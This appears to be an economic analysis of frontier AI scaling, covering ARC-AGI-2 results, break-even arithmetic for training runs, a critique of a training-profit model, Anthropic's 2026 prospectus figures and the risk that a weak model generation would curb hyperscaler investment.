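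### What happened on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published the first version of the test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle is new, a model can't find the answer in its training data. Chollet estimates that pretraining compute grew about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4.5 while the score rose only from 0% to about 10%. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5%. When the harder ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, the leading models scored only a few per cent.

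Small systems did well at first. Nvidia's NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24.03% at about $0.20 a puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it relied on large amounts of synthetic data and on test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters to each puzzle's examples before it answers. General models then overtook it. Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90% at a low cost per puzzle by July 2026. The small systems caught up in December.

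| System | When | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzles | Compute or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot, search only | 2026 | 13.33% | Public set | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| NVARC | 2025 | 24.03% | Private set | About $0.20 per puzzle |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | 2026 | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard | Contest hardware |
| Small model trained from scratch | 2026 | 35.69% | Public leaderboard | 76 million parameters |
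| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Above 90% | Not stated | Large general model |
| Fields Model | December 2026 | 91.25% | Private set | Contest hardware, offline |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December figures and reports that four teams passed 85%.

Chollet built a test on which pretraining alone had made little progress, and a general reasoning model passed 90% on it within about 16 months. This counts against the view that only a new kind of system could solve such puzzles. Chollet can fairly reply that reasoning models differ from the older ones in more than size. They try an approach, check it against the examples and revise it, which ARC Prize (2025) calls a refinement loop. This looks a lot like program search carried out in text.

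The small systems' success is also weaker evidence against scaling than it looks. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winning team's press release, says that Fields Model used open-source AI. If that means a pretrained model, someone else had already paid for a large training run. The 76-million-parameter model is a better test because its makers trained it from scratch. It beat the previous year's winning score but scored far below the top systems.

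A score above 90% also does not prove that a system learns new skills from a few examples. A developer can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them, as NVARC's makers did, and neural networks are ordinarily good at learning one style of puzzle from many examples. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 in the same month, although Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% by December.

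In AlexNot's most useful result, adding search that costs almost nothing raised NVARC's score from 24% to 31.5%, so the search must have solved puzzles that the neural network could not. Case and Danger themselves don't want the field to return to systems without neural networks.

### The bitter lesson

The standard reply to all these proposals comes from Rich Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their systems. This helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a general method that can use more compute, chiefly search or learning, overtakes it. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by examining enormous numbers of positions. Speech recognition, image recognition and Go followed a similar pattern. In the 1970s, researchers interviewed doctors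 and turned their answers into hundreds of if-then rules for diagnosing infections, but the rules left out anything the doctors could not put into words.

The recent ARC contests offer some support. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, one of the winners of an early ARC-AGI-3 prize, credited its gains to better base models and image processing, and found that hand-made tools hurt its results. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game researchers had written a special strategy for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

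Sutton's lesson is strongest as an argument against systems that depend on hand-written rules. It isn't an argument against world models or RL, which learn from data and can use more compute, or against program search, since search is one of the two methods he recommends. In 2025 he criticised language models for learning from what people have written instead of from their own experience, so people who quote the essay to defend ever-larger language models are taking it further than he does.

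It is also a generalisation from past cases, which needed new ideas as well as more compute. The Transformer was one such idea, and it became more valuable as developers scaled it up.

### Would a breakthrough reduce spending?

Funding for the alternatives is still small compared with spending on language models. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new research companies that had raised $23 billion in two years. Anthropic would spend that much on compute and infrastructure in about seven months at its recent rate. Fewer than 35% of the 29 companies had released a commercial product.

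Some people expect a breakthrough to cut the demand for chips. *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, in the Hebrew edition of Globes, suggests that if SSI succeeds, models will become more efficient and size will matter less. But a breakthrough could also raise demand. A developer now serves millions of customers from identical copies of one model. If the model learned something different from each customer, the developer would have to store and load separate changes for each, which could make every answer more expensive.

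Even a very large saving would pause scaling for only a limited time. If LeCun's 42-fold reduction in training samples applied to the whole cost of training a general model, which nobody has shown, it would offset about 2.3 years of growth at fivefold a year. Developers have usually spent savings from better methods on better models, and could do so again. LeCun's systems, AlphaZero's successors and SSI's models would also run on much the same chips as language models, so data centre owners could switch to the new method. They would lose less than the companies that had spent most on the old kind of model.

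Program search is the main exception, because AlexNot runs on ordinary processors. If search like this took over much of the lengthy reasoning that language models now do, customers would need fewer GPUs for each task. On current evidence, search works best as an addition to a neural network, and researchers still have to show that it can handle problems much less tidy than coloured grids.

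## When does a larger training run pay for itself?

A larger training run pays for itself if it brings in enough extra profit to cover its extra cost before competitors catch up. With a 60% margin and a six-month lead, a run that costs an extra $2 billion must add revenue at a rate of about $6.7 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was about ten times that rate by late 2026, so a leading company can plausibly recover the cost of a single run. Recovering the cost of all the research behind it is much harder and depends on revenue continuing to grow fast.

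### The break-even rule

The run pays for itself if:

R × m × T > C

A larger training run pays for itself when R × m × T exceeds C. C is the extra cost of the run compared with what the company would otherwise have done, R is the extra yearly revenue from the better model, m is the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers), and T is the length of the lead in years. If C is $2 billion, m is 0.6 and T is 0.5, then R has to exceed 2 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5), or about $6.7 billion a year.

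The same run is much more likely to pay for itself at a company with higher sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. At that rate it would take in about $68 billion a year, so the run has to raise its sales by about 10%. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so it would have needed to raise sales by 51%. A start-up with $1 billion in sales would need to grow nearly eightfold.

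The extra revenue from a larger run includes sales the developer would otherwise have lost. Keeping $6.7 billion of business from going to a rival is worth as much as winning $6.7 billion of new business, so a run can pay for itself even if the developer's total revenue stays flat. But customers who switch developers add nothing to the industry's revenue, so each run can make sense for its developer while the runs together lose money.

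A larger training run can't pay for itself if the company loses money serving customers, however long its model stays ahead. In 2024 Anthropic's gross margin was −94%, so it spent $1.94 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports that the company hoped to reach 50% in 2025 and 77% by 2028. Tom's Hardware estimates that it had already reached 85% in the first half of 2026, or 66% after marketing and the fees it pays to the cloud companies that resell Claude. The 66% figure is better for judging whether a training run pays for itself, because those fees rise with sales.

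A bigger model can also make existing sales less profitable. Lohn estimates that a model with ten times the training compute costs about 3.2 times as much to serve. If serving takes 15% of revenue and every customer moves to the bigger model at the old price, serving would rise to 47% of revenue. On revenue of $68 billion, that is an extra $22 billion a year, far more than the $2 billion training run. A developer can avoid this by charging more for its largest model, finding cheaper ways to serve it, or keeping most customers on smaller models.

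### How long a lead lasts

Three recent leads lasted between two and seven months. GPT-6 Astra held the top ECI score for 67 days before Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November 2026. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 nearly matched o1 after four months. Epoch AI used the open-weight GLM 5.3 to attack Firefox about seven months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos over its hacking ability, though that comparison covers only one skill.

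The table shows the extra yearly revenue that a $2 billion run needs for leads of different lengths.

| Length of lead | At a 60% margin | At a 66% margin | At an 85% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 days | $18.2 billion | $16.5 billion | $12.8 billion |
| 4 months | $10.0 billion | $9.1 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 6 months | $6.7 billion | $6.1 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 12 months | $3.3 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.4 billion |

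The revenue needed depends more on the length of the lead than on the margin. Cutting the lead from six months to 67 days nearly triples that revenue, while varying the margin across its whole range changes it by less than half.

In practice, extra revenue fades gradually as competitors improve. If it halves every h years, it adds up to the same total as h ÷ 0.69 years at the starting rate. Extra revenue that halves every four months therefore adds up to almost as much as six months at the starting rate.

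A company can also keep its lead in sales after losing its lead on benchmarks. By September 2026, customers who had been using Claude a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, even after Anthropic counted those who had cut back or left. But about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage, The Indian Express reports, and many of them can leave without breaking a contract.

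Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which is some evidence of how quickly a lead erodes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to weaker models. Users had disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and he found OpenAI's Astra impressive. Astra can explain only a little of the slowdown, because OpenAI did not begin releasing it until 3 September. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, is nearing saturation.

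If customers left for better models, the lead from a larger run is valuable but brief. If existing uses are nearly saturated, a larger run has to make new kinds of work possible to pay for itself.

### The research behind the run

The $2 billion in the example covers only the final run, and final runs accounted for just 10% to 23% of research compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. Much of MiniMax's 23% comes from training its Hailuo video models. Without that training, the share falls to about 12%, which is an underestimate because the total still includes the research on Hailuo.

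If a training run typically accounts for a tenth of research spending, a $2 billion run is part of a $20 billion research programme. With a 60% margin and a six-month lead, the whole programme would need $67 billion of extra yearly revenue, about as much as Anthropic's run rate. This test is too harsh, because a company can reuse the research in later models. If the research kept its value for two years, the programme would need about $17 billion a year.

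Which costs to count depends on who is deciding. A company that has finished its research has already spent that money, so it should count only the final run. An investor deciding whether to fund the next programme should count all the costs, including research.

A company's research spending can also shorten its own lead, because competitors can skip much of the exploration by reading published work, training on a leading model's answers, or learning that an idea works. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Anthropic may have earned money from such use, but its prospectus gives little detail on how much, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue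 Growth*.

Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs because they need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. With only three companies and wide error ranges, the evidence isn't enough to determine how much cheaper it is to follow than to lead.

### A model of the most profitable run

The break-even rule takes the extra revenue as given. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, try to derive it from the quality of the model. They assume that each potential buyer needs a minimum quality before the model is any use to them. As quality rises, the model passes more of these thresholds, and the company can charge more:

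p = ω·f(q) − δt

Here p is the price per token, q is quality and t is the number of tokens sold. The constant ω sets how much buyers will pay, and δ sets how far the price has to fall to sell more tokens. The function f(q) represents the buyers whose thresholds the model has passed:

f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ, or ln q when γ = 0

The parameter γ describes how quickly the number of new buyers falls as AI models improve, which makes it the most important unknown in the economic model.

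| Quality | f(q) at γ = −1 | f(q) at γ = 0 | f(q) at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 7 | 2.08 | 0.88 |

At γ = −1, equal gains in quality add equal numbers of buyers. At γ = 0, each doubling of quality adds the same number of buyers. At γ = 1, f(q) can never exceed 1, so even a perfect model would gain little over a good one.

Quality depends on the number of parameters, n, and the number of training tokens, d:

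q = min(a·n^α, b·d^α)

The constants a and b measure how efficiently the developer's methods use parameters and data. The smaller of the two terms sets the quality, so a larger model with no extra data is no better. With α at about 0.3, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies n and d by about 3.2 each and raises quality by about 41%.

The company then chooses n, d and t to maximise its profit:

profit = p·t − (6nd + 2nt) / E

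E is the number of operations a dollar buys. Training takes 6nd operations and serving takes 2nt.

Hao and Merrill calculate an upper limit on how fast the most profitable training bill can grow as chips and methods improve. Using Epoch AI's trends, they assume that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute each year and that methods become three times as efficient. The limit also depends on γ, which describes how demand responds to better quality. It is 7.59-fold a year at γ = −1 and 4.11-fold at γ = 0, their default guess. Because training compute is growing fivefold a year, they conclude that developers are scaling too fast if γ is 0. Current growth would be profitable only if γ were about −0.77 or lower, which would mean that better quality keeps attracting buyers at a nearly constant rate.

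### Problems with the growth limits

The comparison mixes units, because the limits apply to training cost in dollars and the fivefold figure is growth in operations. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, fivefold growth in operations means 3.65-fold growth in dollars, close to the 3.5-fold that Epoch AI estimates for training costs. This is below the 4.11 limit, so the calculation no longer shows overspending at γ = 0. In the formula for other values of γ, the break-even point moves from −0.77 to about −0.62.

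The 7.59 figure also appears to be an arithmetic slip, since their formula gives 8.62 with α at 0.3.

A more serious problem is that these are only upper limits, and the best growth rate could be far lower. The limit also jumps from 1.37 as γ approaches 0 in the general formula to 4.11 in the separate formula for γ = 0. A tiny change in demand shouldn't triple the best growth rate, so the 4.11 limit is probably very loose.

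Their profit formula leads to a simpler result when γ is below 0, quality is high and serving costs are small compared with the price. Making the model 1% larger then raises gross profit by 2α|γ|%, because a better model sells more tokens at a higher price. It also raises the training bill by 2%, because the data has to grow with the model. At the most profitable size, the extra gross profit equals the extra training cost, which gives:

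best training bill = α × |γ| × gross profit

With α at 0.3, the company should spend 30% of its gross profit on training if γ is −1, and 15% if γ is −0.5. The last column of the table shows how fast the optimal training budget would grow under this rule, assuming the same trends in chips and methods.

| γ | Limit as printed | Limit recalculated | Best growth in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.59-fold | 8.62-fold | 5.5-fold |
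| −0.5 | Not given | 2.9-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0 | 4.11-fold | 4.11-fold | Almost flat |

Growing spending 3.65-fold a year is most profitable when γ is about −0.82. Correcting the units makes current growth look more affordable, but replacing the upper limit with the most profitable rate makes it look less affordable. The result is close to the −0.77 that Hao and Merrill published.

All these growth rates assume that only quality changes demand. But companies also adopt AI because they hear about it, build tools around it or train their staff to use it. If the number of buyers doubled for those reasons, gross profit and the best training bill would both double at the same quality. Training's share of gross profit is therefore a better test than the growth rate, because it doesn't depend on the size of the market.

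Hao and Merrill also assume the company has no competitors. A monopolist never loses its lead, so their model leaves out the T in the break-even rule. Competition lowers the price a company can charge, which weakens the case for a larger run, but it also threatens the revenue of a company that stops improving, which strengthens the case. The model can't show which effect is stronger.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued that there is no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop soon, because the value of AI grows much faster than its intelligence. In the model, γ would be below −1 if demand rose faster than quality. Hao and Merrill leave out that case, as well as the possibility that better models will speed up AI research. Either could justify faster spending, but anyone who relies on one has to show that it is happening.

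### When data runs short

A shortage of data changes the result. Hao and Merrill consider a company that trains on all the data it can get, D, and chooses a model size to match. Compute grows with D², and its cost in dollars grows with D² ÷ E. Demand doesn't affect how much the company should spend. If D stopped growing while chips kept improving 1.37-fold a year, the best amount to spend on training would fall by 27% a year, because the same run would get cheaper and a larger one would add nothing.

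They conclude that if developers are already short of data, current spending growth is unequivocally too fast. This is too strong while data is still growing, because datasets growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate in the *International AI Safety Report*, would support 6.25-fold annual growth in compute. Their conclusion applies once developers run out of new data, around 2027 by Nesov's figures. Even then, developers could repeat data or spend more on RL, and the model covers neither option.

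### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Its accounts are the best public evidence on whether frontier AI pays. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, down from 201%. Its operating loss narrowed from $2.14 billion to $693 million.

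The net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 and can exchange the loan for ten shares worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $50, the note is worth $500, and the company must record a $400 loss under accounting rules, although it has paid nothing.

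Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that this charge grew with Anthropic's valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. Existing shareholders bear a cost because they own a smaller part of the company when lenders convert their loans into shares. But the charge does not show whether training pays for itself, and it is largest when investors are most optimistic.

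Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion for the half-year, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, adds that the company's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash. Paying staff in shares is a cost to the owners, so the operating loss is a fairer measure of the business.

In the accounts for single quarters, the result depends heavily on the timing of new chips. The compute figures in the table are calculated from the half-year total, Tom's Hardware's figure for revenue per dollar of compute, and the nine-month increase in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

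| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% while its revenue rose 47%. The company attributed much of its loss to $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. If compute had stayed at 48% of revenue, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

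Anthropic had about $13.9 billion left after serving costs in the first half of the year. It spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, or 43% of that gross profit. In Hao and Merrill's model, the best share is only 30% even at γ = −1, and other published estimates of α would put it between 18% and 37%.

But research in one half-year mostly pays off in later ones. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would bring in about $34 billion of revenue in half a year. If serving still took 15% of that, the earlier research bill would be 21% of gross profit, the profit-maximising share when γ is about −0.7. Anthropic's spending is therefore reasonable if revenue keeps growing and too high if growth stops. The model also assumes that a company maximises profit, whereas Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) commits it to balancing shareholders' financial interests with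 a public purpose.

Without the $5.9 billion it spent on research compute, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $5.2 billion for the half-year. A full year of research compute at that rate costs about $12 billion, which at a 66% margin equals the profit on $18 billion of revenue. Stopping research would therefore increase profit over a year only if the company lost less than 55% of its sales at the first-half rate. It might well keep enough customers for a year, but competitors would have caught up by the next one.

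### Paying for chips before the revenue arrives

Anthropic has to order most of its compute years ahead. By the end of September its commitments had reached $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the next 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $127 billion in revenue over those 12 months, which means growing about 27% every quarter. It grew faster than that in the third quarter, but growth had already slowed sharply.

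Dario Amodei said early in 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year when the company had planned for tenfold. If a company orders chips that cost 55% of its expected revenue and then earns half of what it expected, the chips cost 110% of its actual revenue.

Anthropic has some protection against such a mistake. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale. It can also cancel its contract with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, with 90 days' notice after early 2027. But it owes at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, largely regardless of whether it uses the capacity.

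These commitments change the cost of a training run. When customers want more compute than the company has, as Anthropic says has consistently been the case, chips used for training can't serve them. In the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on compute for serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue, so moving $2 billion of that compute to training could cost up to $14 billion in sales. The actual loss would be smaller because the company could rent replacement chips. If those cost 50% more, the run would effectively cost $3 billion and, with a 60% margin and a six-month lead, would need to add $10 billion in yearly revenue to break even.

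If demand instead falls short, the company can train on idle chips at little extra cost, because it has already agreed to pay for them. Weak sales could therefore make a larger run look cheaper to the company, while also making its original chip order look like a mistake.

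## Would a weak generation end the investment?

One weak generation probably wouldn't end the investment, though it could slow it. The companies that build data centres have kept raising their spending through several disappointing models and sharp falls in their share prices. But they have not yet faced a weak generation from every leading developer at once, and most of them now need outside money. A second weak generation in a row would threaten the investment much more than the first.

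### Who decides

AI investment depends on separate decisions by several groups. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic choose whether to start a training run. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies behind most AI data centres, choose how much to spend on buildings and chips. Shareholders and lenders supply money when those companies' own cash runs short, and governments can help or delay construction.

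A developer needs to believe that its next training run will produce a better model, and it needs enough cash to pay for that run. Anthropic has enough cash. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic held $131.8 billion at the end of September, and that suppliers including Nvidia and Alphabet agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. Its November listing raised about $79 billion more. Together, these come to about $237 billion, more than three times what Anthropic has promised to pay suppliers over the next 12 months.

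Public shareholders can't overrule Anthropic's management, because the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote. The company could also slow down for reasons unrelated to returns. On listing day, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors' opinions matter more to OpenAI in the short term. It filed confidentially for a listing in June and will probably sell shares by early 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). A poor model just before the sale would lower the share price.

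Hyperscalers need customers for the capacity they build, and their shareholders need a return. Goldman Sachs found that investors want to know where each company has an advantage in AI, which products will earn money, how long the heavy spending will last, and what it will return over the next two to five years. Asianet Newsable's *Investors Seek Clarity on AI Investment Returns and Tech Strategy* reports the bank's view that many of these questions remain unanswered. A weak model would make them harder to answer, even though none of them is about benchmark scores.

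Lenders have the least to gain from a very successful model, because they get back only the loan and the interest. Suppose a lender puts 2 units of money into a training run and receives 2.2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The lender needs a 91% chance of success to break even. An owner who puts in the same amount and would receive 10 needs only a 20% chance. Lenders therefore have good reason to lend to companies with other income, or against data centres with signed customers, rather than finance single runs.

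Political pressure on AI investment doesn't depend much on how good the next model is. Governments have their own reasons to keep building. IT-Online, citing the research firm GlobalData, reports that the United States is supporting domestic AI infrastructure and China is trying to make its own chips. Voters can create pressure against building. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, November's midterm elections in the United States showed that voters want stricter regulation of data centres.

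### How a weak model could cut off the money

The main danger is that hyperscalers can no longer pay for all their data centres themselves. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion. A year later it was minus $45.2 billion, according to a Financial Times tally in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. To help fill the gap, Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is seeking $95 billion.

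Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* reports a forecast by the credit-rating agency Moody's for six companies: those three, Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave. Moody's expects their capex to rise from about $800 billion in 2026 to more than $1 trillion in 2027. In the year to June 2026, their operations generated $644 billion after dividends. That amount would have to grow by 55% to cover $1 trillion. If it grew by 25%, the rate at which Alphabet's revenue was growing in the third quarter, the companies would still need about $195 billion in outside funding.

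Moody's thinks most hyperscalers can take on more debt, but warns that higher funding costs could eventually slow the companies with the least financial room. A weak generation could make that happen sooner by making lenders doubt that customers will fill the new data centres.

The companies have also committed to spending years ahead. By mid-2026 the five hyperscalers in Moody's group had about $2.8 trillion of future commitments, most of which Moody's doesn't count as debt. About $1 trillion is for data-centre leases that have not yet begun. The companies couldn't easily cancel these contracts, so spending would stay high for a while after a disappointing model. The contracts would also make the eventual loss larger if too few customers came.

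All of this depends on abilities that models don't yet have. Bengio and colleagues describe developers as "betting" that computing power will remain important, and think progress could plausibly slow or level off before 2030. The hyperscalers share that bet because the developers are among their largest customers. Anthropic alone owes at least $269 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If its models stopped improving and its sales stalled, those companies would have to worry about whether it could pay.

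Some suppliers would also lose as shareholders. At the listing price of $83, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were each worth more than $100 billion. Such stakes have already hurt Alphabet's results. International Business Times Australia's *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO* reports that the company took an $8.2 billion hit in the third quarter, mainly from a fall in the value of its SpaceX shares, and missed analysts' profit forecasts. One company's weak model could therefore reduce a supplier's sales, reported profit and share price together.

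UBS, the Swiss bank, says weak capability gains are among the developments that would change its forecast. In a November note summarised by Asianet Newsable, it listed three signs of a lasting turning point: a marked slowdown in AI developers' revenue growth, weaker use of cloud capacity, and too little extra usage as AI gets cheaper. It would also reconsider if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for compute, if capability did not improve in line with larger investments, or if tighter financing made hyperscalers less willing to fund new projects.

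A weak generation is only one of these six dangers. Revenue growth has arguably begun to slow already, at least at Anthropic, and UBS expects spending almost to level off even without a weak generation. It forecasts AI capex of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, which is growth of 40% in 2027 and 7% in 2028.

### Why the spending could survive

Customers already want more compute than the hyperscalers can supply, much of it for existing models. In the third quarter, revenue grew 103% from a year earlier at Google Cloud, 62% at Oracle's cloud business and 48% at Microsoft's Azure. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that analysts were trimming their capex forecasts in November while companies that rent out chips said customers were lining up years ahead.

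Large companies don't seem to be waiting for the next model either. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and found that none planned to cut the AI budget and 73% expected to raise it (*Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*). The survey ran from May to July 2026, before the worst of the autumn's market falls. Many of the executives expected to wait years for a payoff, which suggests that some of their spending is a bet on better models.

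The demand figures make the investment look safer than it is, because developers rent much of the capacity for training models. After a weak generation, developers might rent less, and chip owners would have to find other uses for their chips.

How much a weak generation would reduce investment depends on what the chips could earn from inference. Suppose a data centre costs 10 to build and run. Over its life it brings in 15 if developers keep scaling up their training, and 8 if it can only run existing models. It breaks even when the chance of continued scaling is 29%. If a weak generation cuts that chance from 60% to 35%, the expected revenue falls from 12.2 to 10.5, so the data centre is still just worth building. If inference would bring in only 5, the break-even chance rises to 50%, and at 35% the company should cancel the project. A hyperscaler can therefore tolerate a weak new model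 much better than weak demand for the models it already serves.

Rivalry also keeps companies spending. A developer whose model disappoints can't assume its competitors' models will too, and it may lose existing customers if it stops investing. That pressure is strongest when only one company has a weak model. If every leading developer had a weak generation for the same reason, such as a shortage of data, none would lose much by waiting, provided it trusted the others to wait as well.

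### The odds on one more run

A training run can be worth making even if the company isn't confident it will succeed. Suppose a run costs 2 and pays 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It is worth making whenever the chance of success is above 20%. At 60%, the expected profit is 0.6 × 10 − 2, or 4. If a disappointing model cuts the chance to 35%, the expected profit falls to 1.5, but the next run is still worth making.

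This example assumes that the disappointment changes only the odds. Other things may change with them.

| After the disappointment | Cost | Payoff | Chance needed to break even | Expected profit at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the odds have changed | 2 | 10 | 20% | +1.5 |
| Success would also lead to another profitable run | 2 | 14 | 14% | +2.9 |
| Customers need the chips, so the run costs more | 3 | 10 | 30% | +0.5 |
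| Rivals catch up twice as fast | 2 | 5 | 40% | −0.25 |
| The run costs more and rivals catch up faster | 3 | 5 | 60% | −1.25 |

The payoff of 10 is generous. If the run costs $2 billion, it has to bring in $10 billion of gross profit. With a 60% margin and a six-month lead, that requires extra sales at a rate of about $33 billion a year, roughly half of what Anthropic was taking in by the third quarter of 2026. A payoff of 5 would require about $17 billion, but with a payoff that small, a disappointing model does stop the next run. The size of the payoff matters at least as much as the odds of getting it, and a company that has just released a weak model has reason to lower its estimate of both.

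A second disappointment would also do more damage than the first, because it could push the chance of success below the break-even point of 20%. A fall from 60% to 35% means the weak result was about 2.8 times as likely if the next run was going to fail as if it was going to succeed. An equally discouraging second result would cut the chance to 16%. This assumes the two results are independent evidence. If both came from the same faulty batch of data, the second would add little.

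What the company would learn can justify one more attempt. If a success would open the way to a further run with an expected profit of 4, the same as the original run, the total payoff is 14 and the break-even chance of success falls to 14%. The company should then go ahead at 16%, though the margin is small. A third disappointment would cut the chance to about 6%, and the company should stop.

These figures apply much better to a single training run than to the industry. A developer with a few billion dollars at stake can afford several failures, but a hyperscaler that borrows hundreds of billions can't treat failures as experiments.

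### What happened after earlier disappointments

Spending rose sharply after the disappointing models of late 2024 and 2025, which so far supports those who expect it to continue. In the third quarter of 2025, just after GPT-5's launch, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $113 billion on capital expenditure. A year later they spent $207 billion, 83% more. OpenAI also raised its compute budget sharply for 2026. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

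Falling share prices didn't stop the hyperscalers from spending either. In January 2025, Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value in a day because investors feared that DeepSeek's cheaper methods would reduce demand for chips. That is close to one of UBS's six warning signs, but spending kept rising. In February 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were on course to lose a combined $900 billion of market value after the industry unveiled plans to spend $660 billion that year, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech’s ‘breathtaking’ $660bn spending spree reignites AI bubble fears* (2026). By October, just four companies planned to spend about $740 billion in 2026.

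This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Reasoning models were improving quickly in 2025 while larger pretraining runs disappointed, so AI progress as a whole never stalled. The hyperscalers could also still pay for most of their building with their own cash. Nobody has yet seen how they would respond to a general stall while they needed to borrow.

### The sell-off of October 2026

By July, investors had begun to lose patience with AI spending. Fortune (2026) reported that a tacit agreement, under which technology companies could spend freely on AI as long as their revenue kept rising, was breaking down. Alphabet's shares had just fallen more than 7% after it reported its first negative free cash flow since its 2004 listing and raised its capex plan. The following week, Microsoft's shares rose nearly 9% in after-hours trading because its cloud business was growing faster, while Meta's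 fell 7.5% after its free cash flow dropped by 91% (UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* compares the two).

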